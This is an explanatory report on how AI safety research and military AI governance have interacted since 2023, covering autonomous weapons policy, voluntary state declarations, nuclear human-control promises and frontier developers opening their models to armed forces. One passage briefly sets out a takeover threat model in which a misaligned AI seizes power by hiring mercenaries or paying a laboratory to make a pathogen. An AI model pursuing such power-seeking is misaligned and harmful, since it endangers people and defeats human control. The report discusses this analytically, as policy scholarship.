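# Frontier AI safety and military AI governance since 2023

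## Two separate fields and the charge that AI safety ignored war

AI safety is research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm through error, misuse or loss of control. Military AI governance is the effort to set rules for armed forces' use of AI, from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. Both fields concern software that may act in ways nobody intended, but they remained largely separate until about 2023, and critics charged that AI safety had ignored war. The charge matters more in practice now that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, let armed forces use them.

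People who work on AI safety study how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment), how to understand what happens inside it (interpretability), how to find dangerous abilities before release, and how to contain a model that misbehaves. Computer scientists and philosophers started the field. Many of them were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and whose donors paid for much of the early work. They discussed their ideas at machine-learning conferences and on a few online forums. Most people in the field feared future AI systems that might escape human control or help a terrorist build a biological weapon.

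Military AI governance grew out of disarmament diplomacy and humanitarian law. It was built by diplomats, military lawyers and human rights campaigners who feared that machines would kill civilians and nobody would be held responsible. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that want a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but the United States does not want one.

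The technology also kept the fields apart. Armed forces had used AI for decades, but for narrow tasks. The Belfer Center at Harvard gives the example of DART, a late-1980s program that the US military used to plan the transport of people and supplies. The US Department of Defense (which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025) made AI a strategic priority only around 2017, when it set up Project Maven to bring machine learning into its work faster. Maven's early software recognised objects in drone footage. Safety researchers, meanwhile, worried about general systems that did not exist yet. A language model that can summarise intelligence reports and draft plans concerns both fields.

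Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, gave another reason in 2020. He said the bodies that write civilian AI rules tend to leave out military matters on purpose, because states agree more easily without them.

### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and the crew that launches it does not pick the particular radar it will hit. Noah Tan argues in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Harpy already met the Pentagon's technical definition.

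A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends, while a person formally decides. Gospel, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, is one such system. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry, describes Gospel and a related system, Lavender, as prediction algorithms that automate the selection of targets in bulk. An officer approves the strike and a crew carries it out, often with ordinary munitions.

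On paper, semi-autonomous weapons differ from autonomous ones in having a person between the choice of target and the attack. In practice that person may have little time or information, and may fall into automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it. The classification also depends on policy. Tan describes the Altius drones of Anduril, a US defence company, which can recognise and track targets and complete a whole mission under a supervisor who may intervene. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. That procedure makes the drones semi-autonomous, but they could be autonomous under a different one.

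The laws of war apply to both kinds of system. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell soldiers and military objects from civilians and to target only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target. These duties fall on people, but none of them requires a human to make the final decision to fire. They are harder to meet when the weapon makes that decision. A sensor that recognises a radar signal does not detect civilians living nearby, so whoever launches the weapon has to judge proportionality in advance, for a whole area and period of time. However, the US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

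### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It classifies weapons by what the operator does rather than by how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself after activation. An operator-supervised one does the same, but a person can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank.

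Even that distinction is unclear in some cases. In an example from Tan, published in Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt individual tanks because they belonged to the original group, and who would be responsible if it hit something else.

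The central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As the Congressional Research Service explains, people must decide how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, and must judge that its use will be lawful. The weapon may then choose among targets. Press accounts often wrongly report that a person must control the weapon or approve each strike. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 US government paper, the right level of judgment differs between weapons, theatres of war and even functions of a single weapon.

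*Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, a law-of-war centre, reads the standard more strictly. It says operators must remain able to understand a system, intervene in it and override it. The directive supports part of this reading. Designers must provide clear procedures for switching functions off, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI require them to make it possible to disengage a system that misbehaves. But the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons with no supervising operator, and such a weapon can pass review.

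Much of the directive concerns testing and approval. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or get new input from an operator. Lawyers must review it, and three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A slightly different group of three must approve it before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are certain supervised defences against incoming missiles and other equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

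An AI safety researcher would recognise much of this, including the requirement that testers look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". But the standard of success is military. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The Pentagon expressly rejects aiming for the lowest possible risk, which it could reach only by never attacking.

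Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the directive, told reporters in January 2023 that it did not prohibit any particular weapon and did not cover early research (Breaking Defense). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clarify the ambiguous wording on human judgment. The department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders have trouble checking how it works.

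For AI safety, the directive's most important limit is that it applies only to weapon systems. A program like Gospel, which produces a list of targets and is separate from any munition, would seem to fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the software that spans the "kill chain", from detection to attack, as a weapon system in its own right.

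In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up AI adoption, but some of its vocabulary resembles that of alignment research. For instance, it defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.

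Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put the "appropriate levels" phrase into law and define it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control, and the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses and forbid AI to make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The senators also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the weapons. The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two thirds for the office that would check whether the weapons work.

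### The blind-spot claim

Several authors have made the blind-spot claim, that AI safety research and policy neglected military AI, but they do not all mean the same thing by "neglect".

Aguirre saw the neglect of autonomous weapons as a missed chance to practise governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Writing in 2020 for readers worried about existential risk, he argued that the weapons are an early test for AGI governance because the two problems are similar. In both cases, rivals feel pressure to race, governments and armies get involved, secrecy gets in the way, and control may fail. Early versions of both are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent. To govern AGI, rival states would need to develop habits of cooperation. He thought this would be easiest with autonomous weapons, since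 most AI researchers opposed an arms race, the public disliked the weapons, and few companies had much to lose.

He also pointed to a technical problem the two subjects share. A commander needs to predict what a weapon will do, but an enemy that also has autonomous weapons can exploit a predictable machine. Designers then have a reason to make their weapons less predictable and faster, until machines on both sides react to each other too quickly for people to step in.

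This is where Aguirre saw the largest cost, and he put it as a simple calculation. Suppose a war between human armies would kill N soldiers and has a probability p of leading to a nuclear exchange that kills M people. Replace the soldiers with machines and the N deaths disappear, but the probability of the nuclear exchange becomes q. The expected deaths are N + pM with soldiers and qM with machines, so the machines cost lives overall whenever

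(q − p) × M > N.

Aguirre took N to be tens of thousands at most and M to be between one and seven billion. With N at 50,000 and M at one billion, an increase in risk of one in 20,000 cancels the benefit. A sceptic who answered him used a larger N. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. With that N, the break-even increase is about one in 1,500, which is still small, and the sceptic accepted that the nuclear risk outweighed some of the direct effects. The arithmetic does not determine the actual increase, q − p. Aguirre expected it to be positive, mainly because of speed and unpredictability, but he had no measurement of it.

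The claim that autonomous weapons are an easy first case has become hard to defend. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A four-star command gives these weapons a constituency they lacked before. Aguirre's argument that governments need the practice may still hold, but autonomous weapons would now be a hard case to practise on.

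Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, saw military AI risks as neglected in a more literal sense, with too few people and too little money devoted to them. Christian Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, judged the risks of AI-enabled warfare "under-studied and under-funded". Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* attributes this to the largest organisations concentrating on humanitarian harm. That left few people, with even less funding, to study what Ruhl called strategic risks, such as faster decisions in a crisis, automation bias, accidents in complex systems, and competition that tempts rivals to skimp on safety. Ruhl also thought that a treaty against "killer robots", which attracted the most advocacy, was not the most achievable remedy. He advised donors to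 fund research and confidence-building measures, such as notifications or hotlines, that lower the risk of war without limiting weapons, and to start with the states most likely to use autonomous systems.

An adviser to donors has some incentive to find neglected causes, but this diagnosis is specific and faults both fields. By Ruhl's account, the arms-control side too had overlooked something, the crises and accidents that existential-risk researchers care about. Four years later, in Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, Matt Lerner checked the report against events. The report had cited a forecast on whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025, which had resolved as "no". But Ukrainian drones could kill a soldier for around $1,000, not far from Aguirre's estimate that autonomous weapons might kill for less than $400 per death.

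Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, made the harshest version of the charge in 2024. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, she wrote that the AI safety conversation "remains silent" on what are arguably the highest-stakes risks. Aguirre and Ruhl treated military AI as a path to a future catastrophe, while Khlaaf argued that Lavender and Gospel had already contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza, allegedly without anyone having validated them.

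She gave three reasons why such systems escaped scrutiny. First, courts and legislatures lacked the expertise to challenge vendors' claims. Second, evaluations of AI models were too narrow, or too far removed from safety-critical uses, to support the conclusions people drew from them, and corporate secrecy and military classification kept outsiders from doing better. Third, enthusiasts dismissed known failures by pointing to abilities the systems might later gain. The last point applies to the AI safety field as well as to arms makers, since the field's attention to future capabilities can have the same effect.

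Khlaaf's remedy came from safety engineering, the discipline used to make aircraft and nuclear plants safe. Rather than claim that a system is safe in general, its developer must state what the system will do, in which setting and with what tolerable rate of failure, then provide evidence for that claim. Khlaaf argued that nobody had produced such evidence for military AI, and that this was a strong reason for a moratorium on its use.

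In her essay, which opened a research programme, she asserted that AI safety researchers were silent about war but did not measure how much they had written on it. The claim was not true of everyone in the field, as the Future of Life Institute's record shows. Her criticism of evaluations is more durable because it depends only on whether safety researchers' tests can show that a system is fit for a particular military task, not on how much they had written about war.

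### The case against campaigning

Some people in effective altruism had considered autonomous weapons and decided not to take up the issue. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, argued for this position in August 2017, just after Elon Musk and more than 100 other experts called on the UN to ban the weapons.

He began with the moral objection that a machine cannot deliberate about killing, and replied that soldiers mostly do not either. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates, and a gun crew shoots. No single person weighs the whole act. When the procedure fails, people usually blame the commander who set it up, and they could blame the engineers of an autonomous weapon in the same way.

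Governments may go to war more readily when they risk only machines, but Bogosian noted that remotely piloted vehicles have the same effect, so a ban on autonomy would not remove it. He had also modelled the question as a student and found that, if civilians make up half the casualties of war, robots increase total deaths only when governments value the difference between losing soldiers and losing equivalent machines at more than a third of the total cost of war. He thought total deaths could rise or fall. Machines might escalate a conflict by shooting sooner, but a state can accept compensation for a lost drone more easily than for dead soldiers.

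Bogosian expected little from arms control, which he thought works mainly for weapons that states do not consider vital. He also argued that because universities and technology companies, not armies, led AI research, restricting one or two military uses would hardly slow a race towards AGI. Finally, he argued that armies would test AI weapons more strictly than anyone tests civilian software, overseen by ethics panels and international watchdogs, and that AI safety researchers could learn from this. He disclosed that he had begun work on a research proposal for the Army Research Office, and said that his opinion predated the proposal. *On AI weapons* (kbog, 2019), his longer essay two years later, also concluded that there was no compelling reason to oppose the weapons at that time.

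Several of these arguments hold up. The artillery example is a problem for the view that human involvement guarantees moral reflection, and it applies equally to an officer approving targets from a list. The prediction about testing looks weaker, because watchdogs can learn little from a review process the Pentagon rarely discusses or from evaluations of targeting software that only the supplier and the military have seen.

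A separate objection comes from people who mainly worry about a takeover by a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of humans. They argue that autonomous weapons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover. An AI capable of seizing power could hire mercenaries or pay a laboratory to make a pathogen, and a less capable one would gain little from a few armed drones. A ban on autonomous weapons would reduce the damage from one kind of misalignment without making any system better aligned. This is a sound reason for an alignment researcher to work on alignment, but it does not address the risk of war between states or whether software picks the right targets today.

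Neither objection justifies ignorance of the subject. Bogosian opposed a campaign for a ban, but he wanted safety researchers to take part in military testing and lobby for good standards. On that point he was closer to Khlaaf than their conclusions suggest.

The charge that AI safety ignored war was never true of everyone in the field. Bogosian was arguing partly against the Future of Life Institute, which was putting considerable effort into the issue in 2017. In 2018 the institute organised a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons with Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Autonomous weapon* files the subject under existential risk. Still, the two camps barely read each other's work. Aguirre wrote in 2020 that he had a strong impression of scepticism among effective altruists but had not seen their argument in writing. He found the sceptics'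 long posts only after finishing his own.

The institute's work was also limited in scope. Aguirre confined his case to weapons that combine AI with physical armament, and set aside software that helps people with strategy or with identifying targets. Khlaaf wrote about that software in 2024, and it is where frontier models are most likely to be used in war. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports no known public evidence that the Pentagon uses any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The part of AI safety that did pay attention to war therefore focused mostly on armed machines, while general-purpose models were better suited to helping people decide what to attack.

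### Four tests

Whether the gap has closed since 2023 depends on the answers to four questions, and they need not all be the same.

1. Do safety researchers study military use? Experiments, papers and funded programmes would count, provided that they deal with decision support as well as weapons.

2. Do their methods work there? A safeguard built for a public chatbot may fail on a classified network where the developer cannot see what users ask, or against an enemy who is trying to fool the system. Khlaaf's standard applies here: evidence for a stated use in a stated setting.

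3. Do safety rules and institutions cover it? The relevant rules include laws, developers' own policies and the mandates of government testing bodies. Some leave military use out of their scope, as do some of the main reports on AI safety.

4. Do safety and arms-control specialists use each other's results? It would count if treaty negotiators drew on experiments with language models, or if safety researchers designed their proposals around what inspectors have learned from nuclear and chemical weapons. Two groups that write about the same weapon for separate readers would not pass.

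## Voluntary rules from states in 2023 and 2024

Governments presented two sets of non-binding rules for military AI at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. One was the Call to Action from REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The other was the US-drafted Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Both cover far more than the autonomous weapons that diplomats discuss at the CCW.

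The CCW talks had stalled by then. A clear majority of states wanted a treaty, but the group could not even agree on what "lethal autonomous weapons systems" meant, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. Because the group needed consensus, its results were modest. Instead of a treaty, the United States promoted "responsible AI", which the Pentagon had been developing since 2018. This approach lets armed forces use AI widely if they follow good practice in testing, training and oversight, on the assumption that existing law is sufficient.

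### The Call to Action

DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) describes the Hague summit as the result of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament, which had called on the government to work on something stronger, a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. Some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended the summit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023).

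Most of the 25 points in the REAIM (2023) Call to Action recognise a problem or call for research on it. The signatories agreed to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI. They wanted human oversight that allows for people's limited time and capacity, and personnel who understand the weaknesses of the systems they use. They saw risks in adopting AI too late as well as too early. They acknowledged that AI is developed mainly in the civil domain, and asked companies to share their policies on responsible use. The text prohibits nothing and does not mention nuclear weapons.

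According to the American Society of International Law note, 57 governments agreed to the 2023 REAIM call to action, although the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), spoke of more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. They included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the hosts had not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not join. China joined but did not sign the US Declaration or the text of the next REAIM summit.

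### Ten measures for an armed force

The US Declaration is more specific. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduced the final text of November 2023 with a commentary. Only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, had helped develop the Declaration; Chris Jenks was an adviser to the US Army on the law of war. They stress that "military AI capabilities" covers decision support, intelligence, payroll and recruitment as well as weapons. The Declaration therefore applies to programs that only recommend targets, such as Gospel, which Directive 3000.09 appears not to cover.

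Its measures, lettered A to J, ask the following of an armed force:

- A. Adopt the principles and put them into practice. A government's endorsement is not enough, because the military organisation itself has to act on it.
- B. Take steps, such as legal reviews, to make sure that it will use AI in line with international law. Training in the law of war and procedures for reporting violations would also count. The force should consider how AI could help it protect civilians.
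- C. Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of applications with serious consequences, including weapons. The reviews under Directive 3000.09 are the American example.
- D. Work to minimise unintended bias. The word "unintended" leaves room for deliberate bias, for instance in software that screens personnel for promotion and favours those with language skills.
- E. Make sure that the relevant staff take "appropriate care" when they develop, deploy or use AI. This is the vaguest of the ten.
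- F. Use methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that its own specialists can understand and audit. The measure gives outsiders no such access.
- G. Train the people who use a system or approve its use, so that they know its limits and do not accept its suggestions automatically.
- H. Give every system an explicit, well-defined use and engineer it for that use.
- I. Test each system rigorously for its defined uses throughout its life, with stricter tests where failure would do more harm. If a system keeps learning after deployment, check that its safety features still work.
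- J. Build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves. Steene and Jenks give the example of automatic self-destruct systems on space launchers, which react faster than a person could.

Measures H and I resemble Khlaaf's standard of evidence for a stated use in a stated setting. They are hard to apply to frontier models, which developers build for general use. An armed force could still comply by defining each task it gives the model, such as summarising intelligence reports, and testing the model on that task. Measure F would be harder to satisfy because frontier developers usually keep their training data and methods secret, even from customers.

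Endorsing states also promised to implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they had done. The text sets no deadline or common format for this information and gives no one the right to carry out inspections.

### What the United States changed before November

The February text had twelve statements, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. Ten of them became the measures above, the statement on continuing discussions moved to the list of commitments, and the statement on nuclear weapons was dropped.

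That statement asked states to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* had called it a central proposal of the February text. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks do not explain the deletion. One plausible reason is that most of the states the United States hoped to attract have no nuclear weapons. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* mentions that the United States had also asked other nations to agree to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, which suggests it was pursuing the matter separately.

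A comparison of the two texts shows several smaller changes.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all critical actions | No mention |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" only |
| Principles for military AI | Adopt, publish and implement | Adopt and implement |
| Senior oversight | All high-consequence applications | High-consequence applications, overseen "effectively and appropriately" |
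| Auditing | Auditable, with no auditor named | Auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
| Training | Understand the system and make informed judgments | The same, and reduce automation bias |
| Protecting civilians | Legal compliance | Legal compliance, and considering how AI could protect civilians better |
| Switching systems off | States should design systems with this ability | An example of an appropriate safeguard |
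| Exports | A topic for future discussions | No mention |

Most of the changes give states more freedom, though the new passages on automation bias and civilians add to what is expected of them. The most striking deletion is "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of Directive 3000.09. Both versions call for trained people who can make judgments "informed" by the context, but the final text nowhere requires human judgment over the use of force itself.

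### Endorsements, and a process that stopped

The February text had no publicly announced endorsers for more than eight months. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group, which Steene and Jenks put at 32 states. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* (2023) reported 31. The revised text followed on 9 November, according to *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. In mid-November, Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post reported 45 endorsing countries, with China absent. On 22 November, Vergun (2023) gave the number as 47 in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, a Pentagon news story.

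By March 2024 the number of endorsing states had reached 54. That month the State Department held a first plenary meeting with 161 participants from 60 countries (Akin, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The Declaration contains no expiry date or withdrawal procedure, so states can keep applying the measures, but the United States no longer convenes the meetings. In October 2025 it also voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI it had previously supported, objecting that the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised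 control over the technology and American forces.

### Bletchley and frontier AI

Harris announced the endorsements on the day the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, while she was in Britain to attend it. The summit was about frontier AI, and the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported its joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories were worried about deliberate misuse of highly capable general-purpose models and about losing control of them. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns, and said developers of frontier AI had an especially strong responsibility to test their systems for safety.

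The Bletchley Declaration does not mention military use, either to exclude armed forces from its scope or to set expectations for them. The US Declaration has no provision on frontier models or the companies that build them. Yet both documents call for similar measures, such as testing throughout a system's life and safeguards against unintended behaviour. In the same week, some of the same governments made separate commitments on frontier models and on armed forces, with nothing to connect them.

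Leaving military uses out of the Bletchley Declaration may have made agreement easier, as Aguirre had suggested of civilian AI rules in general. China endorsed that declaration but not the American one on military AI. The omission mattered less while armed forces mainly used specialised software. Once they began to use frontier models, it left open whether the safety tests promised at Bletchley should cover military tasks, and who should run those tests.

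### Seoul and the nuclear promise

The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with nearly 100 countries represented. Its Blueprint for Action contains 20 actions in three areas: the effects of military AI on peace and security, how to implement responsible AI, and future governance. The text, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, calls for responsible use throughout a system's life and addresses companies and universities as well as states. It also includes a call to prevent the use of AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, one of the few places where the REAIM texts overlap with AI safety researchers' concerns.

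The most contested addition was the sentence on nuclear weapons that the United States had removed from its Declaration. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the signatories considered human control and involvement essential in actions concerning nuclear use. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint. China attended but did not sign, mainly because of the nuclear language, according to Just Security. Just Security also found that the Blueprint gave too little detail on how states should carry out the 20 actions. The organisers of the 2026 summit in A Coruña tried to fix this.

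The wording came from a paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in August 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it, the three states promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) observes that efforts to govern AI in nuclear command have centred on keeping a "human in the loop".

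On 16 November 2024, two months after Seoul, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This was a notable step for China after its refusal in Seoul, but the promise was narrower than the 2022 formula, which also covers actions that inform the decision. Those could include interpreting radar signals or assessing whether an attack is under way. Under the Lima wording, a state could automate its early-warning analysis as long as a person made the final choice, even if that person had a few minutes and no other source of information.

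Even the broader formula is unclear. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that states broadly agree on human control but have yet to define which actions it covers. An article in War on the Rocks adds that there is no simple way to verify such promises, and that an operator may trust a system too much or, when speed is critical, too little. Both problems also arise with conventional decision-support systems. A rule that a person must decide does not specify how much a machine may shape that person's judgment beforehand.

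The nuclear promise has survived the change of US administration better than the Declaration has. An American representative at the Conference on Disarmament reaffirmed the 2022 commitment in October 2025, as quoted in the online encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. But no nuclear-armed state supported a UN resolution that Mexico proposed that month on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that governments readily reject the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to ruling it out.

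Presidents Trump and Xi appear to have reached a broader agreement when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which might not include individual strikes, as the first description would. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted a week later.

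### What voluntary rules can do

Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the US Declaration "incredibly significant" and thought it could offer a practical path to binding rules, according to CNAS. Its clearest advantage is speed. The United States published a first text in February 2023, had 32 states backing a revised version by November, and was planning working groups with them the following March. The CCW talks had produced little beyond general principles in nine years. The Declaration moved faster because a state that disliked it could stay out but could not block everyone else, as it could at the CCW.

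The Declaration's endorsers included countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America as well as American allies, according to an article in War on the Rocks. That is a wider group than one might expect for a text drafted in Washington. But Russia and China did not endorse it, so it could not restrain the rivals that American planners worry about most. China signed only the vaguest of the REAIM texts.

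Without common reporting, it is difficult to tell whether the Declaration changed how any armed force tests or uses AI. Kahn described the measures as "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to", which helps explain the rapid endorsements but suggests that the measures required little of some armed forces. Steene and Jenks trace several measures to existing Pentagon or NATO policy. Much of what the United States promised was therefore already written policy, while a state with no policy on military AI would have had substantial work to do. The working groups might have helped such states, but they had less than a year before the process stopped.

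Campaigners for a treaty thought this approach was harmful. An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty on autonomous weapons. The history of the Hague summit gives this some support, since the summit was held after a parliament had asked for work on a treaty. Meanwhile, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was urging states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

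Still, there is little evidence that voluntary rules delayed a treaty. The United States had opposed one before it wrote the Declaration, and the consensus rule had already held up talks in the CCW. Some states endorsed the Declaration and still sought further action at the UN. Austria took autonomous weapons to the General Assembly in 2023 and then agreed to chair a working group under the Declaration. The hosts of the Seoul summit brought the wider subject of military AI to the General Assembly in 2024.

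The objection that voluntary rules bind nobody has held up better. One change of government ended the Declaration's meetings, and no state had legal grounds to complain. A treaty would have been harder to abandon, but the United States probably would not have joined it. The realistic alternative was a treaty among other states. It might have set a standard, but it would not have constrained the country whose companies build many of the leading models.

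REAIM has also lost support as its texts have become more practical. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore (2026), counted 40 endorsements of the A Coruña document a few weeks after the summit, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul Blueprint. American withdrawal probably explains part of the fall. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, also said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

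## Frontier developers open their models to armed forces, 2024 and 2025

While governments were writing voluntary rules for military AI, frontier developers already had their own, some of them in usage policies, the contract terms that limit what customers may do with a model. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's and Meta's policies explicitly banned military use, Anthropic's banned weapons and battlefield management, and Google had publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. Two years later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies and arms makers.

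### Google's pledge after Project Maven

Google made its promise in June 2018, after months of protest over the AI it had developed to analyse drone footage for Project Maven. Thousands of employees had signed a petition in April asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned in May, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published AI principles a few days later.

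Google said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so. It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

A test based on principal purpose works for a missile's guidance system. It works less well for software that labels vehicles in drone footage, because the labels injure nobody but an officer may use them to choose a target. A language model has no principal purpose. Google also said it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something for a particular customer, which gave it some room to sell general-purpose tools. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or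 Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to its principles.

### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned any "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day, OpenAI rewrote the policy to tell users not to "harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example, and removed the words "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept revealed it two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). In the changelog to its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI says only that it made the text "clearer" and added guidance for particular services.

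The change allowed armed forces to become customers and use ChatGPT for procurement, coding or document analysis, provided they did not use it for weapons or to cause harm. The Intercept looked through the custom chatbots on OpenAI's site and found signs that US military personnel were already using them for paperwork. The year before, OpenAI had declined to say whether it would enforce its ban on military use.

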